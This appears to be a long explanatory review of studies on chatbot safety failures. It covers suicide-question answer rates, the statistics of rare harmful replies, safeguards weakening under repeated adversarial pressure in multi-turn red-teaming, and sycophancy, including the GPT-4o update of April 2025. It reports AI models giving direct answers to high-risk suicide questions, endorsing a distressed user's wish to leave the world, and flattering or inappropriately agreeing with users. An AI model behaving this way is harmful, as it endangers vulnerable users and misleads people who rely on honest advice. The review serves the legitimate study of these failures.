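Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured those rates by repeating the study on newer models in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. In March 2026, they put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Llama. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times in its consumer app and 100 times through the programming interface that developers use, for a total of 30,000 replies. The table sorts the results for the consumer apps, where each pair is one question put to one chatbot.

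| Risk level of question | Pairs | Direct answer in 0–5 of 100 runs | In 6–94 runs | In 95–100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 30 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| High | 25 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Medium | 50 | 10 | 12 | 28 |
| Low | 25 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Very low | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

In 122 of the 150 pairs, the app made the same choice about whether to answer directly at least 95% of the time. Most of the variation involved medium- and high-risk questions.

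The apps gave 1,347 direct answers in 5,500 runs of high-risk and very-high-risk questions. Of these, 697 came from question-chatbot pairs in the right-hand column and 625 from pairs in the middle column. Only 25 came from pairs that rarely produced direct answers, so at most 2% of the direct answers could be random failures as defined here. For pairs in the middle column, the reply a particular user gets is a matter of chance, but the high rate of direct answers results from the combination of question and chatbot.

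The rate of direct answers to one very-high-risk question varied widely between chatbots. Gemini's app answered it directly 83 times in 100, ChatGPT's 25 times, Grok's 16 times, Llama's once and Claude's never. This question accounted for 125 of the 138 direct answers at that risk level. Through the programming interface, with no company instructions, Claude answered it directly all 100 times. Cantor and colleagues conclude that the safety of the consumer apps depends heavily on the controls that companies add around the model.

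These counts don't measure harm directly, because a direct answer isn't always harmful and may be the right response for someone asking for help. The researchers chose the questions to span the risk levels, so the 2% figure can't be applied to real users' messages in general. The automated grader agreed with human coders on only 90% of the high-risk replies they checked, so some of the 25 rare answers may be grading errors, and the grader may have missed others.

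In a separate repeat, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran the same questions 100 times each on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 through the programming interface. Most of its authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes a competing mental-health chatbot called Ash. Out of 600 replies to very-high-risk questions, GPT-5 gave no direct answers, GPT-5.2 gave one, and GPT-5.1 gave 82, of which 81 were to a single question. Those 81 clearly depend on the question, while GPT-5.2's one answer looks like a random failure.

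### Rare failures in a widely used product

The expected number of harmful replies is the failure rate multiplied by the number of replies. Cantor and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT health-related questions every day. Suppose it receives 20 million such messages in a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. It would then give an average of 20 harmful replies a day, and the chance of a day with none would be about two in a billion. At that rate, a user who sent one message a day would wait, on average, more than 2,000 years for a harmful reply.

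As in the control-chart example, a small share of messages may cause much of the harm. Estimating the total harm therefore requires knowing both which messages people send and how the chatbot responds to each.

Models that look safe in a single test can still fail at very low rates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models without trying to get around their safeguards. With one reply per request at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

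So many samples also give the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests that got only safe replies would still show at least one "harmful" reply. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were much rarer than this, at least on Olmo's replies, but some of the rarest failures may still be the judge's errors.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. Some rewordings changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. In one extreme case, Microsoft's Phi-4 failed about one time in a million on a request about spreading xenophobia, but 19% of the time on the most harmful rewording. If users phrase the same question in their own ways, failures that look random may come mostly from a few wordings, and a tester who repeats one wording 10,000 times wouldn't discover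 this.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a tester sends one message n times and gets only safe replies. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher rate a clean result would be even less likely. Taking logarithms gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 samples with no harmful replies. If one reply is harmful, it takes about 47,000 samples.

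| Samples, all safe | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is inaccurate for so few samples. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks, with more at high temperatures. Three samples are reasonable for estimating the usual reply, but they would miss a 5% failure rate about 86% of the time. Even a score of 0 out of 100 in the study by Cantor and colleagues is compatible with a 3% failure rate.

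Broadwater found that failure rates for most prompts settled after about 20 to 50 samples, which is enough to measure fairly common failures but not to exclude rare ones. The paper also states that small samples systematically underestimate the rate, which is hard to reconcile with its own model of independent trials, where estimates from sets of three samples average out to the true rate. A single set of three is still unreliable, because for a prompt with a 5% failure rate, most sets will show no failures and a few will show a rate of 33% or more.

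Developers who can alter a model can estimate how often it gives rare harmful replies without drawing as many samples. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. If the altered version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful reply, that reply counted as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Outsiders can't use it on a closed product such as ChatGPT, and the experiments covered only single messages.

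A bound also applies only to what the tester sampled. Repeating one message 30,000 times does not establish the rate of harmful replies to a rewording of it. Sampling 30,000 different messages from real traffic limits the average rate but could miss a dangerous minority. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, and clinicians found no case of suicide risk in which the user got no crisis resources. Automated screening and clinical review together identified at most 536 conversations that involved suicide or self-harm, so the bound for those conversations is about 0.6% at best, compared with 0.015% if 3/n is applied to all 20,000. Even 0.6% is optimistic, because clinicians read only part of the flagged set.

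### Whether a known failure rate is an accident

If a company knows that its chatbot will produce an average of about 20 harmful replies a day, one can fairly object that these are not accidents. On Deming's view of common causes, the company is responsible for them. The daily total would even be fairly predictable, falling between 12 and 29 on about 19 days in 20 if the failures are independent.

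The company still can't tell in advance which 20 of the 20 million messages will get a harmful answer, so "random" accurately describes who is affected, though not the total number of harmful answers.

The objection also assumes that the rate is stable, which is true at most within one version of a product. In tests by Stamatis and colleagues, the share of direct answers to high-risk questions was 34% for GPT-5, 79% for GPT-5.1 and 56% for GPT-5.2. A company that applied one version's rate to the next could be wrong by a factor of two.

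## Do safeguards weaken predictably as a conversation gets longer?

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The statement responded to cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may at first point a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

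The statement describes drift only loosely, without giving failure rates or the length at which problems start. The word "degrade" could also mislead, because the model's weights, which are set in training, stay fixed during a conversation and only the context changes.

Later experiments found that failure rates rise when a simulated user keeps pressuring the chatbot, often within the first few replies. There is much less evidence that length alone causes the rise.

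### Accumulated chance and a rising rate

A longer conversation is more likely to include a harmful reply even if the failure rate per reply stays constant. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 is 63%. Evidence of drift therefore has to show that the rate per reply rises as the conversation continues.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a death or relapse, makes this distinction precise. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to chatbots by recording the turn at which each conversation first fails. If n conversations are still safe before a given turn and d of them fail at that turn, the hazard is d/n. The share of conversations still safe is the product of 1 − d/n over every turn so far. With a constant hazard of 1%, this share falls to 37% after 100 turns, which looks like decay even though the hazard stays the same.

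The hazard can mislead too, because the mix of conversations changes from turn to turn. Suppose half of all conversations have a 20% hazard at every turn and the other half have a 1% hazard. The overall hazard is 10.5% at turn 1. By turn 10 it has fallen to 3.4%, because most of the riskier conversations have already failed and left the count. The chatbot appears to get safer as conversations get longer, even though the hazard within each conversation stays the same.

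Among real users, the bias could easily be in the opposite direction, because distressed people may talk for longer. Suppose 10% of users are distressed, get harmful replies on 5% of turns and stay for 100 turns. The rest get harmful replies on 0.1% of turns and leave after 10. The failure rate would be about 0.6% at turn 5 and 5% at turn 50, again without any conversation becoming riskier.

A convincing study would follow the same conversations from start to finish and continue them after the first failure. It would also need to separate the effect of length from the effect of what the user says, which is much harder.

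### Repeated pressure on three open models

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) kept every conversation going after the first failure. It tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, three models that anyone can download. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, Meta's content classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

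Salmani and Lewis count depth in messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the short conversations, each side produced two alternatives at each of its turns, which gave a tree with 2,048 paths by depth 11. They grew ten trees for each model and request. For the long conversations, they followed 50 unbranched conversations under each of 50 random seeds, or 2,500 for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

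| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Accumulated chance can't explain these figures, because each one is a rate per reply. A changing mix of conversations can't explain them either, because no conversation ended early. The first column is imprecise because each tree contains only two first replies. Ten trees therefore give 20 samples, and finding no failures in 20 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. But the later falls are far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

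About 70% of the decline had happened by the sixth reply. On average, the safe share fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by 19 more over the next 45 replies. A user could reach the sixth reply in a few minutes, so a developer wouldn't have needed 100-message tests to discover the problem.

The main difficulty is that the user's messages also changed. Salmani and Lewis ran the same classifier on the simulated user's messages to check whether the user had simply become more aggressive. The share of user messages labelled safe generally rose, and after about depth 30 to 40 it stayed near or above half for much of the conversation, while the assistant's replies continued to get worse. Openly harmful wording in the latest message therefore can't explain the whole decline, although a mildly worded follow-up may still pursue the original request.

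Salmani and Lewis say they did not isolate the effect of conversation length. Repetition, the user's accumulated messages and the assistant's earlier replies all grew along with it. They also note that scoring with the full conversation in view may affect the results, because a classifier might give the same reply a harsher score when the text around it looks worse.

*TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user says they intend to treat themselves. Unsafe guidance appeared in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. The content of the follow-up messages is a more likely cause than a gradual effect of length, which wouldn't produce a jump followed by a partial fall.

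The same study shows that a model that looks safer on a single-turn test can be more likely to turn unsafe later. One model gave unsafe guidance in 25.8% of its first replies, compared with 33.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. But 96.2% of the first model's conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

### Simulated users with mental-health problems

Most of the conversations behind chatbot incidents have little in common with persistent requests about weapons. They are closer to the conversations in SIM-VAIL, the mental-health audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues. It used 30 simulated users, each with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for a risky plan. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the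 users, with instructions to stay in character and try to bring out a safety failure.

Each simulated user talked to nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta three times each, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user judged that a relevant failure had occurred. A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored each exchange in isolation for concerning behaviour, from 1 to 10. This prevented the rest of the conversation from influencing the score, but the scorer could also miss replies that were harmful only because of what had come before.

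Concern rose with the turn number across the 810 conversations. The rise was steeper for simulated users with mania or psychosis than for the others. When the researchers grouped the conversations by the shape of their scores, they settled on four types:

- **Low risk:** scores barely rose at all.
- **Gradual escalation:** scores climbed over several turns.
- **Early escalation:** scores jumped after the first turn and stayed high.
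- **Recovery:** scores rose and then fell again.

Only gradual escalation matches the usual picture of safeguards wearing down. But the boundaries between the types are blurry. The four types scored 0.32 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 means complete separation.

The intraclass correlation of 0.75 between repeated runs suggests that chance played a limited part in the escalation. If escalation usually began with an unlucky reply, three runs of the same pairing would often end very differently, and the correlation would be lower. The quarter of the variation that lay between runs includes chance in the simulated user's messages and the scoring, as well as in the chatbot's replies.

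Chance could matter more within any single chatbot than the 0.75 correlation suggests, because large differences between chatbots push the correlation up. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score was close to the minimum of 1, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average. The correlation also compares overall scores for whole conversations, so it doesn't show whether repeated runs escalated at the same turns.

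*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied when chatbots first fail in a conversation. GPT-5.2 played 50 virtual patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The patient either followed a plan that escalated slowly whatever the chatbot said, or adapted each message to the chatbot's previous reply. A conversation ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary set for that patient, for example by promising that nothing could go wrong, taking on the role of a therapist or endorsing self-harm.

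The planned approach led to a breach in 87.3% of conversations, on average at turn 9.21, compared with 88% and turn 4.64 for the adaptive approach. About half of the breaches were absolute reassurances, like "You will definitely be fine". Such promises can reinforce an anxiety disorder, but they are far less serious than encouraging suicide, so these percentages aren't rates of serious harm.

Despite the paper's title, a high breach rate over 20 turns could come from accumulated chance alone. The average timing of the breaches allows a rough check. If the chance of a breach were a constant 9.8% per turn, 87.3% of 20-turn conversations would also contain a breach, but it would come at about turn 7.3 on average. The breaches in the planned condition came later than that, which suggests that the chance of a breach started low and rose. The patient's messages were escalating at the same time,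 so the rise may reflect their content rather than the conversation's length.

If the risk of a breach had been the same at every turn in the adaptive condition, breaches would have come at about turn 7.2 on average. They came at turn 4.64 on average, which suggests that the risk was highest near the start and then fell, partly because the most fragile conversations had already ended. The same chatbots therefore failed early or late depending on how the patient behaved. If length alone wore down safeguards, the patient's approach should have made much less difference.

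### The Assistant Axis

The model doesn't change during a conversation, so any explanation of drift has to start from the context. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how conversations affect the internal workings of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Similar kinds of behaviour tend to produce similar activations, so researchers can use them to measure how far a reply is from the model's normal manner.

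The researchers first had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five instructions, for 1,200 replies per character. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the replies in which it had properly taken on the character, and did the same for its replies as an ordinary assistant.

Call the assistant's average a, and the average across all the characters r. The Assistant Axis is the difference between them:

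v = a − r

The researchers placed a new reply on the axis by averaging its activations to get h, then projecting h onto v. They multiplied the matching entries of h and v, added up the products and divided by the length of the vector v. A high value means the model is operating much as it does when it acts as an ordinary assistant, and a low value means it has moved towards other characters.

They then ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. Coding and writing kept the models close to the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user. The messages that moved a model furthest included emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience.

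Conversation length may have had little to do with these movements, although they looked like drift on a graph. The content of the latest user message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position at each turn therefore seems to depend largely on the latest message rather than on its previous position. By the definitions used here, that is closer to a disposition with an emotional or philosophical trigger than to drift. The two are hard to separate completely, since what a user writes at turn 15 depends on the previous 14 turns.

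Models far from the assistant end don't always give harmful replies. Lu and colleagues asked models to play a character in one turn, then asked them a harmful question in the next. The model's position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Models at the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies.

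The paper also includes a few conversations that resemble reported incidents. In one, a simulated user became attached to Llama 3.3 70B and gradually withdrew from other people. The model's position fell over the conversation, and the model eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while limiting how far the activations could move, the model treated the messages as signs of serious distress. This is good evidence that the activations affect the outcome, but a handful of conversations is too few to estimate how often this happens.

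### Earlier replies that stay in the context

A harmful reply becomes part of the context and can make later ones more likely. Suppose each of a chatbot's replies has a 1% chance of being harmful until the first harmful one, and a 30% chance for the rest of that conversation. Across many conversations, the average rate of harmful replies would rise from 1% at turn 1 to about 12% at turn 50 and 19% at turn 100.

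A graph of those averages would show a smooth decline in safety, but in each conversation the failure rate would jump once, at an unpredictable turn. This meets the definition of drift because the failure rate per reply rises with length, but random failures trigger the increase. A researcher could detect this pattern by calculating the failure rate only in conversations with no earlier harmful reply. In this example, that rate would stay at 1%.

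Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the idea directly. In roughly 500 of their conversations, they replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more for concern with a safer version and let the conversation continue. For comparison, they also continued each conversation from the original reply. The chatbots behaved better after the safer version, but only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. This difference did not fade significantly over five turns. A concerning reply does influence what follows, but most of the concerning behavior remains when that reply is replaced.

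*TAF-MED*'s figures fit the same explanation. The second reply was unsafe 54% of the time when the first was safe, and 88% of the time when the first was not fully safe. Some of this gap must come from the questions themselves, since a question that gets one unsafe answer is likely to get another.

*DelusionEval* (2026) can separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the chatbot's own earlier replies. It takes a stretch of conversation and varies how many of the preceding messages the chatbot receives. It then fits a statistical model with one term for the amount of context and another for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. If the first term fell to zero once the second was included, the chatbot's earlier replies would explain the apparent effect of length.

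### Attractor states

Conversations may also have attractors, the mathematical term for states that a system settles into from many different starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for them by having pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both sides were copies of the same model, the debates began alike, but their final replies fell into a region characteristic of that model. Some debates were repeated with three random seeds and ended in similar regions, as did discussions without assigned sides.

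The paper also describes an earlier Anthropic finding that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. Each reply involves random sampling, yet the way these conversations end is fairly predictable. Drift could work similarly, with chance affecting individual replies more than the outcome.

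No humans took part in Ko and Geiping's debates, and the researchers measured style and opinion rather than harm. When they paired different models, each tended to shift the other's style and opinions towards its own, and some had a much stronger effect than others. A human would presumably also influence the style and opinions a model ends up with.

These results raise another doubt about Salmani and Lewis's experiment, in which copies of the same model played the user and the assistant. Part of the decline might come from the two copies settling into a shared pattern, which wouldn't happen with a real person. Repeating the experiment with a different model as the user would be a simple way to test this.

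### Getting lost in conversation

Some of the best-controlled experiments on multi-turn conversations concern ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. They presented each instruction both all at once and in pieces, with at most one new piece per turn, and ran every version ten times. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces.

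The researchers divided this loss into two parts. They defined aptitude as a model's score in its best 10% of runs on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still do most of the tasks, but their success varied much more from run to run.

In a smaller experiment with two models, the problem appeared as soon as the instruction was split across two turns, and splitting it across as many as eight didn't make it much worse. Combining all the pieces into one message restored performance to about 95% of the original, so the rewording wasn't the cause. According to Laban and colleagues, the models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

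Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the complete instruction at once. When the instruction came in pieces, about 30 points remained, even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero. As the previous section explained, small differences in rounding can still change a word at this setting. Over several turns, a slightly different early reply can apparently lead to a very different ending.

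In a reply disputing the explanation, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models can still do the task but misread what the user wants. Training rewards helpful answers, so a model fills the gaps with whatever a typical user would mean. If the user then adds another detail without correcting the guess, the model treats this as approval. They point out that large and small models lose a similar share of their performance, which would be odd if the cause were a lack of ability.

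They also improved results by having a second model rewrite the conversation as a single clear instruction. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the rewrite also removes the earlier wrong answers that Laban and colleagues blame. In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation, that nothing in a conversation's history marks which turns matter most. Labelling each earlier message with its relevance improved average scores on all three tasks for all three models they tested.

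All of these studies measure whether a model completes a task, so they are only indirect evidence about harm. A chatbot would fail in a similar way if a user mentioned a stockpile of pills in one turn and hopelessness in another, and it never connected the two. But failing to combine information is different from a safeguard weakening, and a model could easily have one problem without the other.

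### Whether the results apply to real conversations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, most of them instructed to cause a failure. Such tests can show that a chatbot's safeguards give way under persistent pressure, but not how often that happens to the public. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate their simulated messages for realism, and the average score was 4.15 out of 5. In the same study, simulated users without a mental-health problem got significantly less concerning replies. Both results make the study more believable, though the realism of single messages doesn't establish that a whole ten-turn conversation is realistic.

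Logs of real conversations avoid this problem, but the people who talk longest may again differ from other users. A company could find that harm is concentrated after turn 100 simply because people in crisis are the ones who talk that long. Users may also change during a conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that users and chatbots amplified each other's false beliefs in the logs of people with delusions, so by a late turn the user may have changed as much as the context has.

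An investigator could partly answer this by replaying real conversations. They could take one message from late in a conversation and send it to the same model version after 10, 50 and 200 of the preceding messages, repeating each test many times. This would keep the message and the person the same. To separate length from content, the investigator could also replace the earlier messages with an equally long conversation about a neutral topic such as cooking. If the failure rate rose after 200 messages about cooking, length itself would be the likely cause.

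Stopping conversations at the first failure seems to have had little effect on SIM-VAIL's results, which barely changed when Weilnhammer and colleagues extended the conversations that had ended early to the full ten turns. It matters more for Cheng and colleagues, who can't say whether a chatbot that broke a boundary at turn 5 would have kept breaking it or returned to normal at turn 6.

The models' age and size also limit the conclusions. Salmani and Lewis used small models, and all nine chatbots in SIM-VAIL date from 2025 or earlier. In SIM-VAIL, each company's newer versions generally scored better than its older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Only two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations had a reply before the last turn that scored 7 or higher for concern. Drift under pressure is therefore avoidable, at least over ten turns.

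OpenAI has also reported progress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes training ChatGPT to recognise distress better and adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In May 2026, the company announced further work on risk that emerges over time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company put the updated GPT-5 at over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. That would be a large improvement on the open models tested by Salmani and Lewis, although the tests aren't comparable. Without a matching figure for the same kinds of messages early in a conversation, the 95% figure doesn't show whether drift has gone.

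Some conversations also get safer as they go on, which is hard to explain if training degrades over a conversation. SIM-VAIL's recovery group is one example. In *TAF-MED*, about one in five conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one (495 of 2,521). Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had taken on the role of a criminal and was answering unethical questions. The user then asked a series of ordinary practical questions, and the model's position moved back to the assistant end of the axis. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

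## Is sycophancy a learned disposition, and where in training does it arise?

Several of the long-conversation experiments suggest that a chatbot's failures depend more on what the user writes than on how long the conversation has lasted. Sycophancy is the best-studied failure of this kind. If it is a learned disposition, it should recur across users and prompts, favour the user's side, differ consistently between models, and change when developers change the training. If it were only random error, a chatbot would wrongly contradict users about as often as it wrongly agreed with them, and a wrong answer would usually disappear when the user asked again.

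Published tests broadly support all of these predictions. They also suggest that "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, which don't always occur together and may come from different stages of training.

### Agreement with false claims and giving way under pushback

The most direct test asks a factual question twice, once on its own and once with a wrong answer from the user. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, did this with 13 versions of small open models from five families. Each family included a base model, which has had only pretraining, and at least one version with further training. The questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. They inserted sentences such as "I think the answer is B" and measured two quantities:

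lead = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 30%, a lead of about 0.7. A push of 1 toward the wrong answer changes its answer. Another model gives the same two options 98% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6, so the same push leaves its answer unchanged. A tester who counted changed answers would call the second model more resistant, although the user's claim moved both models equally.

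On average, no suggestion made any model less likely to choose the option it suggested, in any of the four sets of questions, whereas random error would have shifted answers in both directions. But some of the shift toward the suggested option isn't deference to the user, since merely mentioning option B as one of the listed options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

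Pushback tests challenge a model after it has answered. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released versions dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. Models with further training adopted the user's answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

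In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. On average, it was 34.2% for messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% for messages that signalled a lot. A user's apparent unwillingness to hear criticism therefore looks like one of the triggers of inappropriate agreement.

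### Social sycophancy

Requests for personal advice often contain no facts that a chatbot could check. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such requests. It defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face" too much, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others.

On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The models avoided clear guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for people. An earlier study, Cheng (2025), found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user mentioned manipulation.

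One weakness of the human comparison is that people who answer strangers online may be blunter than a friend or a doctor would be. Part of the benchmark uses posts from *Am I the Asshole*, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. The researchers picked posts where readers had voted that the writer was at fault and compared the models with the top-voted comments, which were bound to be critical.

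The benchmark's most convincing test needs no human baseline. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts from the forum, had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view, and asked the models for a one-word verdict on each version. In 48% of the conflicts, the models told both people that they weren't in the wrong. A model that applied any consistent set of values would usually have judged one of them to be in the wrong. However, the two permitted verdicts didn't let the models say that nobody was at fault, and the retold story may omit facts that count against its new narrator.

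In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran the benchmark on models available in spring 2026. They used 1,000 conflicts for the two-sided test and another 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged at fault. They sent everything through both the API and the websites that ordinary users see.

| Model | Sided with both people, programming interface | Sided with both people, website | Accepted the user's framing, programming interface | Accepted the user's framing, website |
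|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 45% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | 63% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | 62% | 63% |

The figures for framing are probably too high. They come from a GPT-4o judge, which found the behaviour in 52% of a sample, while two human annotators agreed that it occurred in only 30% of the same sample. The two-sided test doesn't use a judge.

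Klem and Peters ran each website test three times in fresh conversations. No model's rate of siding with both people moved by more than 1.2 percentage points between runs. That alone proves little, because 1,000 coin tosses also give a fairly stable average. Stronger evidence comes from the individual conflicts, 91.4% of which gave the same result in all three runs. If each model had sided with both people at random, at its own average rate, only about 33% would have done so. Whether a model sides with both people therefore depends mostly on the conflict and very little on chance.

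Differences in sycophancy between models are stable only within one measure. Klem and Peters point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on SycEval, a benchmark based on pushback, but as the least sycophantic of the same group on *ELEPHANT*. The results for DeepSeek also show that tests through the programming interface can be poor predictors of how a model behaves on the company's website. Companies may add instructions, filters or memory to their websites, and the study couldn't show which of these mattered. Some of what users experience as a model's disposition may therefore come from the product around it instead of from training.

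These benchmarks mostly concern everyday quarrels. They measure how readily chatbots affirm their users, but not how often this harms anyone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the training of a chatbot that 500 million people used each week, then withdrew the change within days. This created a natural experiment, a comparison that researchers can study but did not arrange.

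OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of the GPT-4o update. The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

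The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. OpenAI's preference training combines several reward signals, which score each reply, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

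OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly gave good results, but none of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch, which it later called the wrong decision. A trial of whether users like the replies is badly suited to finding sycophancy, because it counts a fault as an improvement if the fault makes people like the replies more.

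The episode is good evidence that sycophancy changes with training. The product and its users stayed the same, but the behaviour changed for many people at once, and OpenAI restored the old version in response. The episode can't show which change was responsible, because OpenAI introduced several together and then altered the instructions before the rollback. The size of the effect is also unknown, because neither post gives rates of sycophantic replies before, during and after the update.

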